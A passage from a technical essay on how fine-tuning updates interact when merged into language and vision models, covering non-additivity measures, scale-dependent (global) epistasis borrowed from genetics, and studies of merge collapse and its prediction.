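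A low R does not rule out sign epistasis either. Suppose the base model gives "Yes" a probability of 50%, update A alone raises it to 73%, update B alone raises it to 52.5%, and both together give 71%. B raises the probability on its own but lowers it when A is present, yet R is only about 4% because A's large effect makes up most of the denominator.

Zhu and colleagues' logits give the sign of the interaction for each word, because ε is the merged model's logit minus the additive prediction. The divergence loses these signs by combining the values for the whole vocabulary into one distance. To recover a sign, one has to choose a behaviour that has a direction, such as the log-odds of beginning a refusal instead of an answer. A positive ε would then mean that the merged model refuses more than expected from adding the updates' separate effects. Detecting sign epistasis also requires comparing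 each update's effect with and without the other.

The study nearly did this for programming. It defines a signed interaction in the share of coding problems solved at the first attempt, with the same four terms as ε. But it reports only the difference in the interaction's absolute size between the code-safety pair and the code-mathematics pair. That difference was 4.1 points on one benchmark, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 12.6, and about zero on another. The signed values would show whether the merged models solved more or fewer problems than expected.

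R is an average over 36 combinations of strengths. Because signs can change with strength, it could also hide a reversal like the one in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, where written-out reasoning is suppressed and then returns.

*Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) points out that merging two adapters can harm one task more than the other, and that the same adapter may merge well with one adapter and badly with another. A single value of R per pair cannot show which task is harmed more. Neither can a single value of ε, which stays the same if A and B are swapped, but calculating ε separately for each task's performance would show it.

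Like epistasis in organisms, R depends on the environment. For the code and safety pair, it was 3.0% on mathematics prompts, 6.2% on safety prompts, 8.5% on code prompts and 9.3% on instruction prompts. The wording around a prompt also matters, since putting the same code prompts into the template used in training nearly erased the difference between the two pairs. A value of R therefore applies only to the conditions under which it was measured.

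### Interactions inside the network

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, measured additivity in a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They tested nine language models with between 82 million and 7 billion weights. For each, they started from an adapter already trained on a mixture of five tasks, then fine-tuned it for 40 steps on single tasks and combined the resulting updates in pairs. If h is the change in the activations that an update causes, their error is

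‖h(A and B) − h(A) − h(B)‖ / (‖h(A)‖ + ‖h(B)‖)

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The numerator is the length of ε, calculated for many activations at once, so this measure has no sign either.

At full strength, the typical error ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 across models and was 0.32 for both 7B models. These values are of the same order as the square roots of R, though the two studies used different tasks and denominators. The error grew almost in proportion to the strength of the updates, which fits the second-derivative formula. At 0.3 of full strength or less, every model's error stayed below 0.15, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

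Part of the error came from how Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko added the two LoRA adapters. Adding the adapters' small matrices before multiplying them creates extra cross terms. When they added the complete updates instead, the median error at full strength fell from 0.180 to 0.131. About a quarter of the apparent interaction therefore came from the cross terms, and most of the rest came from the network's nonlinearity. They tested only 16 film-review prompts and one layer, so the result is weak evidence about other inputs.

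A more direct way to detect epistasis is to test whether an update has the same effect in two backgrounds. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, did this with CLIP models fine-tuned on six image tasks. They added update B, at a fifth of its strength, to a model fine-tuned on task A and recorded how the output scores on A's images changed. They then compared this change with two forecasts, one based on the slope of the scores in B's direction at the base model and the other on the same slope at the model fine-tuned on A.

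The forecast made at the fine-tuned model had an average cosine of 0.95 with the real change, compared with 0.12 for the forecast made at the base model. So B's effect on the base model gave almost no information about its effect once A was present. In smaller pilot tests on language models, the base-model forecast was more accurate, with cosines of 0.23–0.68 for a model with 410 million weights and about 0.53 for one with 1.4 billion.

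A cosine of 0.12 implies that the interaction is large relative to B's own effect. If B's effects with and without A are equally long, the difference between them, ε, is √(2 − 2 × 0.12) ≈ 1.33 times as long as either. Consistent with that assumption, Hidekel and Raviv found that the slope's length hardly changed during fine-tuning while its direction rotated. Most of the rotation happened within the first 50 of 2,000 steps, when the weights had moved only about a fifth of their final distance.

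They also checked whether any change of background would have had the same effect. Moving the fine-tuned model a long way in a random direction left the forecast almost as good as before (0.945), but moving it back towards the base along A's own update ruined the forecast. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that random directions barely interact with a code update. Epistasis between updates seems to depend on what the model learned from them, not just on how far they move the weights.

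The interaction can be larger than B's own effect here even when R is only a few per cent, because R compares the interaction with the whole change from the base. That change includes A's effect on its own task, which is usually large, while B's effect on A's task is much smaller. In the CLIP experiment, adding B at a fifth of its strength changed accuracy on A's task by only about 0.26 points on average, and changed 1% of the predicted labels. An interaction of that size is minor for a developer who cares about overall accuracy, but it could matter more to one who tested B for side effects on the base model and wants to rely on the result after adding A.

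### A signed interaction between deleted weights

The super-additive pair of weight rows that Tzanakakis and colleagues found in their DNA model gives a signed measurement of interaction from outside fine-tuning. Removing both rows raised the loss by 2.04, of which 2.01 was interaction, so removing either row alone did almost no damage. When they suppressed both rows at a setting of 0.5 instead of 1, the interaction fell to 0.05, about a fortieth of its full size. Under the second-derivative formula, it would have fallen only to a quarter. An interaction that looks negligible between weakened changes can therefore become severe at full strength, at least for deletions.

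### Three or more updates

There is less evidence on combinations of more than two updates. The quadratic formula that *MAP* fits to the scores of merged models includes interactions between pairs of updates but not triples. For CLIP models, it still explained most of the variance in accuracy, though the share fell once more than four updates were merged. It explained 95% for two updates, 98% for three or four, 94% for five or six, 89% for seven and 87% for eight.

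The remaining 13% includes any curvature in the response to a single update that a square term does not capture, so it does not measure higher-order epistasis alone. Models with eight updates may also lie further from the base, where a quadratic formula is less accurate. The single-update terms may account for most of the 87%, so that figure does not measure how much the pairs contribute.

Hidekel and Raviv's results suggest that the choice of reference model matters here as well. They calculated slopes around a merged model and treated the output scores as additive from that point. They used this approximation to rank all 57 combinations of two or more of their six tasks by merged accuracy, and the rank correlation with the real order was 0.88. As with the averaged effects in biology, an additive description can work better from the middle of a landscape than from one corner.

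Other studies use results from pairs to guide larger merges, but don't measure any interaction. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) merged 392 pairs of updates across 14 vision models and found that the kinds of pretraining that gave the best pairs also did best when all eight updates were added. *SimMerge* (2026) used pairs to learn how to choose a merging method, and its choices still worked for three and four models, although the losses relative to the specialised models grew. Both results suggest that pairs give some guidance about larger merges. They don't show that third-order terms are small, because a ranking can stay the same even when large third-order terms shift every merge in the same direction.

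Measuring the total departure from additivity does not isolate those terms either. Nadaf found that merging four adapters trained on bad data had far less effect than the sum of their separate effects, but that shortfall combines the interactions within six pairs, four triples and the full set of four. A factorial design can also leave the terms mixed if it omits some combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) switched five design choices on and off in small language models and reported signed interactions, most of them small. But it trained only some of the 32 possible combinations, so each estimate for a pair also includes any interaction among the other three choices. Isolating the third-order interaction among three fine-tuning updates would require running the same test on all eight models, from the base to the merge of all three, with each update's strength held constant.

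## How much of the interaction depends on the scale of measurement?

Suppose a base model's log-odds of giving a harmful answer are −4. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 means a 50% chance and negative values mean less than 50%.) Update A or update B alone raises the log-odds to −2, and both together raise them to 0. Each update adds 2 whether or not the other is present, so ε is 0.

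A developer who counts harmful answers gets a different result from the same four models. The rates are 1.8% for the base model, 11.9% with either update alone and 50% with both. Adding the two separate effects to the base rate predicts 22%, so ε measured in rates is 28 percentage points. That is 280 more harmful answers per 1,000 such prompts than the developer would expect from testing each update separately.

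### Global epistasis

This is global epistasis, which Park and colleagues allowed for with their S-shaped curve. The measured trait, y, is a curved function g of a hidden trait, Λ, on which the effects add:

y = g(Λ₀ + a + b)

Λ₀ is the hidden trait of the base, and a and b are the effects of the two changes. In the example, Λ is the log-odds and g is the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds into probabilities. The curve is steepest in the middle, so adding 2 to the log-odds raises a rate of 1.8% by 10 points but a rate of 11.9% by 38 points.

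The interaction in rates therefore depends on where the base model lies on the curve. In each row of this table, both updates add exactly 2 to the log-odds.

| Base log-odds | Base rate | Either update | Both | ε in rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50% | +28 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 50% | 88.1% | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 88.1% | 98.2% | −28 |

Biologists often measure fitness on a logarithmic scale, which gives a third answer. In the first row, each update multiplies the base rate by 6.6, so on this scale the two together would raise it to 79% if they did not interact. The actual rate is 50%, so the updates appear antagonistic, although they were synergistic in rates and did not interact in log-odds.

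*Distinguishing direct interactions from global epistasis using rank statistics* (Carlson, Andrews and Simons, 2025) traces the problem of scale dependence to Ronald Fisher, who called it "metrical bias" and supposed that the right transformation could often remove it.

A curve that always rises can't create or remove sign epistasis, because it keeps the models in the same order. If B lowers the log-odds of harm when A is present, it also lowers the rate of harm. A curve that rises and then falls can create sign epistasis, as in the earlier example of the single smooth hill. *On the incongruence of genotype-phenotype and fitness landscapes* (Srivastava and Payne, 2022) shows the same for three additive mutations when fitness is highest at an intermediate value of the trait.

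As an update gets stronger, the measured rate of emergent misalignment may rise and then fall, because the usual test counts an answer as misaligned only if it is also coherent. The update could first make answers more malicious and then make them garbled. Two updates that each raise the rate might therefore lower it when combined, even if their effects on the hidden trait add.

### How biologists separate the curve from specific interactions

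In a simulation for *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, Sailer and Harms (2017) gave five mutations purely additive effects and passed the totals through a gently flattening curve. A standard analysis of the results found interactions among as many as four mutations, even though they had not put any interactions in.

To correct for a nonlinear scale, Sailer and Harms estimate each mutation's average effect across all backgrounds, add these effects to predict each genotype's value, and plot the measured values against the predictions. Global epistasis makes the points follow a single curve, while interactions between particular mutations (specific epistasis) scatter them around it. They then fit a curve to the points, use it to convert the measurements back to an additive scale, and calculate the Walsh coefficients on that scale.

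They applied this method to seven complete landscapes of five or six mutations. Five were noticeably curved. In a landscape of beta-lactamase mutations, two large pairwise interactions fell to almost zero after the correction, and six of 27 interaction terms changed sign. The curve in that landscape probably came from how the earlier researchers converted resistance measurements into fitness values. All seven landscapes still had significant high-order epistasis after the correction, with interactions among three or more mutations accounting for 2.2% to 31.0% of the variation.

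Otwinowski, McCandlish and Plotkin (2018), in *Inferring the shape of global epistasis*, fitted a more flexible family of rising curves to data from three proteins. All three fitted curves were strongly nonlinear. For some proteins, the curve and the additive effects explained virtually all the variation, while others also had substantial specific epistasis. Newer software such as *MoCHI* can estimate the curve and all the pairwise interactions together, for example from data on every combination of 12 mutations in a piece of a human gene.

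Carlson and colleagues compare how mutations rank in different backgrounds, which doesn't require fitting a curve. If one hidden trait and a rising curve explain everything, mutations should rank in the same order in every background. A large change in a mutation's rank when another is present, beyond what measurement noise would produce, suggests a specific interaction between the two. When they applied this test to two proteins that bind each other, most of the position pairs it picked out were in physical contact. So the interactions that remain after allowing for the curve can reflect the physical structure of the molecule.

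### Doing the same with language models

Part of the curve is already known for language models, because a fixed formula converts logits into probabilities. Zhu and colleagues add effects in logits, so their ratio R does not count the curvature of this conversion as interaction. They call adding in logits "a chosen operationalization of additivity", since other scales are possible.

This covers only the first word of an answer. If a judge model grades whole answers and those past a threshold count as harmful, nobody knows the curve in advance. A developer could estimate it as Sailer and Harms do. With six updates, for example, the developer would measure the harmful-answer rate for all 64 combinations, predict each rate from the updates' average effects, fit a simple curve, and check whether the remaining scatter exceeds the sampling error.

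Without sign epistasis, a single pair of updates can't show whether an interaction comes only from the scale of measurement, because some curve relating additive hidden effects to the measured score could always produce it. In the toy landscape where only the model with both updates is harmful, each update might add 1 to a hidden trait, and the judge might call an answer harmful only when the trait exceeds 1.5. The hidden effects would then add perfectly, and the threshold would produce the entire interaction.

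A third update, C, makes a test possible. If A alone raises the rate of harmful answers more than B alone does, then under any rising curve A with C must give a higher rate than B with C. If A with C gives a clearly lower rate, no rising curve can explain the results.

### What can go wrong

A more flexible curve absorbs more of the interaction. Sailer and Harms point out that a sufficiently complicated curve would explain all the variation as an effect of scale and leave none to epistasis, so they recommend the simplest curve that leaves no pattern in the errors. Even a curve that fits well may not be a useful correction. In binding data from their own group, Dupic and colleagues found that an S-shaped transformation made the best model hardly any simpler. The transformation seemed to work by spreading out the many genotypes with extremely high or low values, and they thought this clustering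 at the extremes was unlikely to be a measurement artifact.

Very low rates cause a more practical problem. Suppose that a base model gives no harmful answers in 100 tries, and that each of two updates alone raises the rate to 10%. The true base rate could easily be 1% or 0.1%. If effects add in log-odds, the expected rate with both updates is 55% for a base rate of 1% and 93% for a base rate of 0.1%. If the increases in rate add instead, the expected rates are 19% and 20%. Testing for interaction in log-odds therefore requires an accurate estimate of a base rate that may be too small to measure. The original GPT-4o, for example, gave almost no misaligned answers.

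Specific interactions also become hard to detect at the flat ends of a curve, because even a large change in the hidden trait barely affects the measurement. Carlson and colleagues' test has the least power there. Brookes, Otwinowski and Sinai (2023) add in *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis* that detection limits can create a flat end, since every genotype below the limit gets the same reading.

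Averaging over prompts can create an interaction that doesn't exist on any single prompt. Suppose half the prompts behave like the opening example and the other half never produce a harmful answer. The overall rates are then half as large (0.9%, 6.0%, 6.0% and 25%). Their log-odds give an ε of −0.28, even though the log-odds add exactly on every prompt that can produce a harmful answer.

The methods above also assume one hidden trait. Carlson and colleagues tested a protein whose binding depends on two traits: how stably it folds and how tightly it grips its target. A mutation that weakens the grip does more damage in an unstable protein, so ranks change between backgrounds and the test indicates specific interactions that may not exist. Harmful answers probably also depend on several traits, such as the model's tendency to cause harm and its ability to write coherently.

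Conversely, a smooth pattern does not rule out specific interactions. *Epistasis and evolution* notes that biologists also use "global epistasis" to mean that a mutation's effect can be predicted from the fitness of its background. Reddy and Desai (2021), in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, show that widespread specific interactions can produce this pattern. Diaz-Colunga, Skwara and colleagues (2023), in *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes*, list both small interactions and a curved readout as possible causes.

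### Biological and statistical epistasis

Geneticists also distinguish biological epistasis, which is interaction in the causes of a trait, from statistical epistasis, which is the variation that an additive model doesn't explain in a particular population. *Beneath the surface of the sum*, an essay on human genetics, gives the example of a trait that is the product of two genes' effects. An additive model explains 80% of the variation if the relevant variant of each gene has a frequency of 50%, but only 17% if the frequency is 5%, although the biology is the same.

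The toy landscape in which only the double mutant differs behaves the same way. Its additive share is 67% when each mutation is present in half the genotypes. If each is present independently with probability q, the share is 2q/(1 + q), which falls below 10% when q is 5%. An experiment that tests every combination of updates puts each update in half the models. Any one public adapter is probably in far fewer of the models people use, so the experiment's additive share may not apply to them.

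The distinction matters most to someone who wants to change one particular genotype or model. The essay simulates people whose trait depends only on interactions between pairs of variants, then removes the variant with the largest average effect to try to lower the trait. The trait often rises instead when the interacting variants are rare, but when they are spread across all frequencies, the additive model captures most of the interaction and the intervention usually works. Similarly, removing the adapter that most increases harmful answers on average could make a particular merged model give more of them.

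### The same prompts in three formats

Scale also turns out to explain an odd result on prompt formats. Zhu and colleagues took 60 programming prompts from public benchmarks and gave them to the same merged models in three ways: as plain text, inside the instruction template that all the training examples had used, and inside a chat template that the base model knew but the updates had never seen in training. A template is fixed wording or markers around a prompt that show where the instruction ends and the answer should begin. The table gives the difference in R between the code-safety pair and the code-mathematics pair, in percentage points. (R is the size of the interaction relative to the merged model's total change from the base.)

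| Format | Difference in R | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 6.9 | 3.7 to 10.9 |
| Template used in training | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| Untrained chat template | 12.5 | 7.7 to 20.9 |

They had predicted that the chat template would also shrink the difference, but it did not.

In a companion study, Zhu traced the drop in R with the training template to its denominator. Both updates had learned to respond to that template, so the divergence from the base model rose about 13-fold, from 0.025 to 0.32, while the interaction did not shrink. An interaction of 0.002 would be 8% of the smaller divergence but only 0.6% of the larger one. Inside the network, each layer created 1.7 to 1.8 times as much new interaction as with plain text.

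Two newly worded instruction templates had much the same effect as the original, so the effect does not seem to require an exact match with the training text. With these three templates, the denominator grew 11- to 35-fold and R fell in all 18 conditions. A passage of similar length that was not an instruction increased both the interaction and the denominator, so R did not change consistently. The chat template did the same.

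On a Llama model with a billion weights, the training template only about halved R. It also didn't keep R low when Zhu merged more updates at full strength. R averaged 0.3% for two updates, 20% for four and 82% for six.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that testing merged models in the training template can miss interference, and they recommend plain prompts. Plain prompts are a useful check, but most chatbot users never send one, because the software adds a template. A low R inside that template does mean that the interaction is small compared with the updates' other effects there. The interaction could still be large in absolute terms, so a report should give the numerator and denominator of R separately.

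Zhu and colleagues tested whether the merged models' code worked, but the results do not settle whether interaction affected the models' programming ability. The smaller benchmark was too imprecise. The larger one ruled out a difference of more than about 3 points between the pairs, but two pairs that interact equally strongly could also show no difference. The models also always chose the most likely next word, so a shift in probabilities could change a program only if it changed which word was most likely.

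### Which scale should count?

One position is that an interaction is evidence about mechanism only if it remains after rescaling. The beta-lactamase result supports this, since two interactions that seemed important mostly reflected how the data were converted. The table of base models also supports it, since the same two updates have an ε of +28, 0 or −28 points depending on the base. A developer who reported +28 as a property of the two updates would mislead anyone who planned to add them to a different base.

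But this position defines "mechanism" too narrowly. Sailer and Harms give the example of mutations that keep improving an enzyme after some other part of the cell has begun to limit growth. The resulting curve is global epistasis, but it also reflects how the cell works. Similarly, a threshold in a model's tendency to refuse requests could be part of the mechanism that produces harmful answers.

The opposing view is that people encounter harmful answers, not log-odds, so an interaction in rates is a real risk. If a company accepts any update that keeps the rate of harmful answers below 15%, both updates in the opening example pass. The merged model still gives harmful answers half the time, even if the effects of the two updates are additive on another scale.

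The harmful-answer rate, on prompts and in a format that match actual use, is the right measure for deciding whether to release a particular model. Before anyone has built the merged model, rescaling may improve the forecast of its rate. A developer who knew that the effects add in log-odds would have predicted 50% from the three other models, whereas adding the rates would have predicted 22%. But nobody has yet shown that harmful-answer rates in fine-tuned models generally add in log-odds, so such forecasts need checking against tested merged models.

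## Does the interaction explain why merged models fail, and can failure be predicted?

Some merged models fail badly even though each of the fine-tuned models they combine works well alone. Researchers call this merge collapse. When one researcher removed the interaction between the updates from inside collapsed language models, the models stayed collapsed. This is surprising, because a failure that appears only when the updates are combined seems likely to come from their interaction.

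### How common is merge collapse?

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged 25 random groups of eight LoRA adapters, drawn from 64 public adapters for the language model Mistral-7B. They measured each task's loss as a share of its original adapter's performance, so a fall from 80% to 40% counted as a 50% loss. In about two thirds of the groups, the worst-hit task lost more than 30%. Only one group kept every task's loss within 10%.

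They also fine-tuned several models on each of eight standard language tests, then merged each model's eight versions with five methods. The table shows accuracy on four of the tests for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. SLERP averages models along an arc instead of a straight line.

| Test | Specialised model | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | SLERP | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
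| Mood of film reviews | 96.0% | 94.5% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Whether one text implies another | 89.9% | 88.1% | 87.4% | 89.5% | 85.9% | 47.7% |
| Duplicate questions | 88.0% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| What a pronoun refers to | 78.9% | 19.7% | 22.5% | 16.9% | 21.1% | 43.7% |

Some of these scores look odd. On duplicate questions, all five methods scored exactly 63.2%, which is about the share of non-duplicates in the test, so the merged models probably answered "not duplicate" every time. The pronoun test has two possible answers, so a model that had only lost the ability to do the task would score about 50% by chance. A score near 20% suggests a systematic error, such as reversed answers or answers in a format the scoring program doesn't accept.

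Cao and colleagues tested whether the losses depended more on the task or on the merging method. The differences between tasks were far too large to be chance (p-values of about 10⁻³⁶ for the language tests and 10⁻⁷ for the Mistral adapters), while those between methods were not significant (0.58 and 0.99). The results show that certain tasks merge badly under all five methods, but Cao and colleagues go too far in concluding that the method hardly matters. On the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, DARE lost an average of 63% and plain averaging only 17%. The significance test can miss even a big difference between methods because it compares the methods' averages against the spread between tasks, which is very wide.

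They also describe the cause as incompatible combinations of tasks, but a task that does badly in one group might do badly in any group. In one of the Mistral groups, replacing the worst-hit task cut the worst loss from 71% to 18% or 19%, depending on the replacement. This would happen if the task were incompatible with those seven partners, which would be epistasis, but also if its skill were fragile in any merge, which would not. Telling the two apart would require merging the same task with many different sets of partners.

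### A limit on every merged model

A theorem in the same paper puts a limit on merging. It borrows from rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of how much accuracy one must give up to compress data. Suppose we feed the same inputs to all the specialised models and compare their hidden states, the numbers in one internal layer. Let Δ be the root-mean-square distance between the two models that lie furthest apart. A merged model has one hidden state for each input, so it can't match both. If it is closer than Δ/2 to one of them, it must be further than Δ/2 from the other. Its mean squared distance from at least one specialised model is therefore at least

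Δ²/4

whatever the merging method. The paper's introduction gives a floor almost twice as high, but the proof derives that higher figure as a ceiling, a distance that some weighted average of the models can achieve if averaging their weights also averages their hidden states. Getting below the floor requires extra information about which specialised model to imitate. This information is the "rate" in the theory, and naming one of eight models takes three bits.

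The floor exists even when updates do not interact. If a hidden value is 0 in the base model, +5 with update A and −5 with update B, and the effects are additive, then the value is 0 with both updates and ε is 0. The merged model has lost both changes and is 5 away from each specialised model, the minimum possible under the theorem. The theorem does not establish how large this distance can be before accuracy on a task drops.

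### Erasing the interaction

Zhu tested directly whether the interaction causes collapse. For two updates, the interaction at layer ℓ is

I_ℓ = h_ℓ(A and B) − h_ℓ(A) − h_ℓ(B) + h_ℓ(base)

where h_ℓ is the list of activations entering that layer. This is the formula for ε, applied to every number in the list, and Zhu calls the result the cross-term. Calculating it takes four runs of the same prompt, one through each model. To erase it, Zhu pauses the merged model at one layer, subtracts I_ℓ from its activations, and lets the remaining layers continue. The subtraction leaves h_ℓ(A) + h_ℓ(B) − h_ℓ(base), exactly the activations that additivity predicts.

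The first trials merged a code update and a safety update at ordinary strength in a 28-layer Qwen model. Erasing the cross-term at layer 3 or 8 had almost no effect, because later layers rebuilt it to at least 99% of its original size in nearly the same direction. After erasure at layer 20, it grew back to 84%. Erasing it at layer 25 left few layers to rebuild it and removed 56% of the non-additivity in the output, as measured by R. Shifting the activations by the same amount in other directions mostly made the output less additive, so the improvement came from removing the cross-term rather than from disturbing the model in general.

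That merge had barely lost any performance, so there was little to repair. Zhu then caused a collapse by adding six updates at 1.5 times their normal strength. The coding score fell from about 0.9 for the coding model alone to 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67 in three sets of training runs. For six updates, the cross-term is what remains of the merged model's activations after subtracting the base activations and the six separate changes. At layer 25 it was about twice as large as the activations themselves. Erasing it there left all three scores unchanged, and erasing it at layer 14 or 20 made the average score worse. Doubling it at layer 25 lowered one score from 0.40 to 0 and another from 0.67 to 0.22, so the cross-term can do harm even though removing it did not help.

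This erasure acted only at the last word of the prompt, so the interaction could have returned as the model wrote each new word. In a follow-up, Zhu held the merged model's activations at the additive values for every word, by running the base model and all six single-update models alongside it. One score rose and two fell, all ending between 0.25 and 0.39, so the merged model was still broken even with the interaction removed at the treated layers.

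Such a large intervention might also do damage that cancels its benefit. If so, a smaller one should help, because the benefit would grow in proportion to the intervention's size and the damage with the square of its size. Zhu removed 10%, 25% and 50% of the cross-term at layer 25 and found that the amount removed made no difference to how likely the merged model was to produce the coding model's answers.

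Zhu found that weakening three updates from double to normal strength in a model with 7 billion weights reduced the average loss in coding from up to 30% to about 10%. Removing the cross-term at double strength recovered at most 4% of the loss. Zhu concludes that the sum of the updates' separate effects causes the collapse, and that the interaction accompanies it without causing it.

### How far the result reaches

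The experiment rules out an interaction in the activations, but the updates could still interact in their effect on the score. This could be global epistasis, as in the earlier threshold example. Six updates could raise a hidden value additively, leaving no cross-term to erase, and still break the model's coding once the total passes some limit. Zhu's collapse may well be of this kind, since pairs of updates at normal strength lowered the score by only about six points on average. Wherever in the model the failure comes from, a developer who had tested the updates one at a time would not expect it.

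Zhu also produced collapse by applying every update at 1.5 or 2 times its normal strength. Cao and colleagues' task arithmetic averages the updates, as Hitit and colleagues' did, so each update in a merge of eight has an eighth of its normal strength. Some of those tasks may have failed because their own updates were too diluted. Cao and colleagues measure losses against the specialised models, so a merged model that had slipped back to the base model's behaviour would count as collapsed. Zhu's experiments did not test collapse from dilution.

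The evidence is also narrow because both collapse experiments used rank-16 LoRA adapters on Qwen models. For the larger model, Zhu had defined collapse in advance as a loss of at least 25%, and only one of the three sets of runs met this definition; the other two lost 24.7% and 23.2%. For reasons that remain unexplained, removing a quarter of the cross-term at every word raised the smaller model's coding score in all three sets of runs, by 0.24, 0.10 and 0.01, but made the coding model's own answers less likely. The interaction may therefore do some harm.

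### Predicting collapse from the size of the updates

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, tried to predict collapse before merging, using only the models' weights. They call a merge destructive if the merged model's average score on six benchmarks is more than 10 points below the base model's, or if the merged model becomes extremely bad at predicting ordinary text.

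Their measure starts with the variance of the updates at each weight, which they call interference. If two updates change a weight by +0.003 and −0.002, the average change is 0.0005 and the variance is 0.0025². The score for a merge is

c√(I/K)

where I is this variance averaged over the merged weights, K is the number of updates, and c is a further multiplier on the average update, normally 1/K. If every weight looked like the example, the score would be 0.5 × 0.0025/√2, or about 0.0009. The warning threshold is 0.0019.

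Of 22 merges, seven were destructive, 15 were harmless, and none fell in between. The score exceeded the threshold for five of the destructive merges and none of the harmless ones. Lee and colleagues had predicted 14 of the outcomes before testing the merged models, and 12 predictions were correct. Nine of those 14 merges were harmless, so always predicting "harmless" would have been right nine times. More impressively, all three merges they expected to be destructive were. But all seven destructive merges used Qwen2.5 models, and four of the five above the threshold contained Qwen's coding model. None of 28 other public pairs without a coding model reached even half the threshold. The score may work mainly because it detects a few heavily trained models.

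Sign conflict between the updates was a poor predictor of failure. TIES is designed to remove changes of opposite sign, but the harmless merges generally had more sign conflict than the destructive ones. The overall size of the updates separated the two groups about as well as the interference score did. This is expected if the updates are nearly perpendicular. Averaging two perpendicular updates always removes half of their mean squared size, so for such pairs the interference score is just another measure of size.

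To test whether size is a cause, Lee and colleagues trained two specialists of their own from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens (words or parts of words) each, merging them was harmless. The researchers then continued training at five times the learning rate for fewer than a billion more tokens. Both specialists got better at their own subject, but the score crossed the threshold, and the new merge fell 20 points below the base model, as the researchers had predicted.

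One of the two collapses that the score failed to predict came from merging Qwen's coding model with the chat version of the same coding model. The two updates are nearly identical, so their variance is tiny however large they are, and their average is roughly a single coding update. With c = 1/2, the merge applies about half of that update. The merged model scored 39.3%, compared with 68.1% for the base model and 64.8% for the coding model. Applying half of one update thus seems to be enough to break this model, even without a second task to conflict with. This agrees with Zhu's conclusion and extends it from small adapters to fully trained specialists. A possible complication is that Lee and colleagues normally merge only the feed-forward layers and keep the base model's attention layers, so the two parts may no longer work together.

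The same explanation might account for the collapse they studied most closely. Qwen's mathematics and coding models score 6.5 and 3.2 points below the base. If effects were additive and proportional to strength, merging them at no more than a quarter of their strength each should lower the score by at most 2.4 points. The actual loss was 18.5 points. Either the updates interact or each does disproportionate damage at partial strength. Telling which would require testing each update alone at the strength used in the merge.

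Shrinking the average update to 2.2% of its length prevented this collapse but left the model hardly different from the base. Lee and colleagues' repair method applies an update of the same small length, concentrated on 0.1% of the weights. The repaired model did somewhat better than the base model at coding. On a harder set of mathematics problems, it solved 30%, against 54% for the mathematics model. The method mostly avoids damage, and it loses most of what the specialists had learned.

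### Predicting it from what the models compute

Comparing weights takes little compute, but quite different changes in weights can have similar effects on a model's behaviour, so Cao and colleagues also compared hidden states, using five examples from each task. They merged all 28 pairs of eight fine-tuned Qwen models and looked for correlations with the performance lost in merging. Pairs with more distant hidden states lost more performance, and the correlation was significant for every merging method except DARE. None of the four measures based on weights, which included cosine similarity and sign conflict, correlated significantly with the loss for any method.

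This contrast is weaker than it sounds. With 28 pairs, a correlation must exceed about 0.37 to be significant. The reported p-values imply correlations of up to roughly 0.6 for hidden states and up to 0.33 for the weight measures. Hidden states predicted failure better, but the weights may also have been informative. In larger merges, Cao and colleagues scored each task by how far its hidden states were from those of the other tasks. They report that every collapsed task stood out, but their figures include exceptions. In one group, the task with by far the highest score lost about 76% under averaging, but two tasks that lost 30% and 40% had unremarkable scores.

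The broadest comparison concerns image models. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, fine-tuned CLIP on 20 tasks and merged all 190 pairs with five methods. They calculated 28 measures for each pair and looked for the weighted sum that best predicted how much accuracy the merged model would retain. For each task, they left out every pair that included it, fitted the weights to the rest, and predicted the results for the pairs left out. The average correlation between prediction and result ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the method and the size of the model, so the measures explain roughly 20% to 50% of the variation.

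The most reliable signal was the distance between the two models' gradients, which show how each model's error would respond to small further changes. Pairs with similar gradients merged better under all five methods. Leaving out the gradient measures lowered the average correlation by 0.13 to 0.15, compared with about 0.01 for leaving out the angles and lengths of the updates. When Zhou and colleagues penalised large gradients during fine-tuning, retained accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, so it isn't yet clear how much a developer can gain by acting on the signal.

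Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, also found the geometry of the weights a poor guide, this time for adapters that teach a language model about separate subjects. They reasoned that if overlapping directions caused interference, a merging method that handles directions more carefully should beat plain averaging, but it did not. However, the merged models answered only about 0.5% of the questions correctly with Llama and 1.2% with Mistral, regardless of the merging method, so even a real advantage would be hard to see.

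Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, also produces almost perpendicular updates. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model on easy tasks involving simulated phone apps, another on harder ones, and a third on both sets together. The updates from the easy and harder tasks had a cosine of 0.06 to 0.10. Merging them gave models that completed 14% to 16% of 168 test tasks, about the same as joint training (16%) and more than twice the base model's 7%. But on partial credit for unfinished tasks, the merged models scored 0.45 and 0.46, significantly below the 0.54 from joint training. Because the study covers only one pair of updates, which merged without collapsing, it can't show whether the angle between updates predicts a collapse.

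### Why the predictors disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once we look at what each study was trying to predict.

| Measure | Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of updates | Loss relative to specialised models | No significant correlation (Cao and colleagues) |
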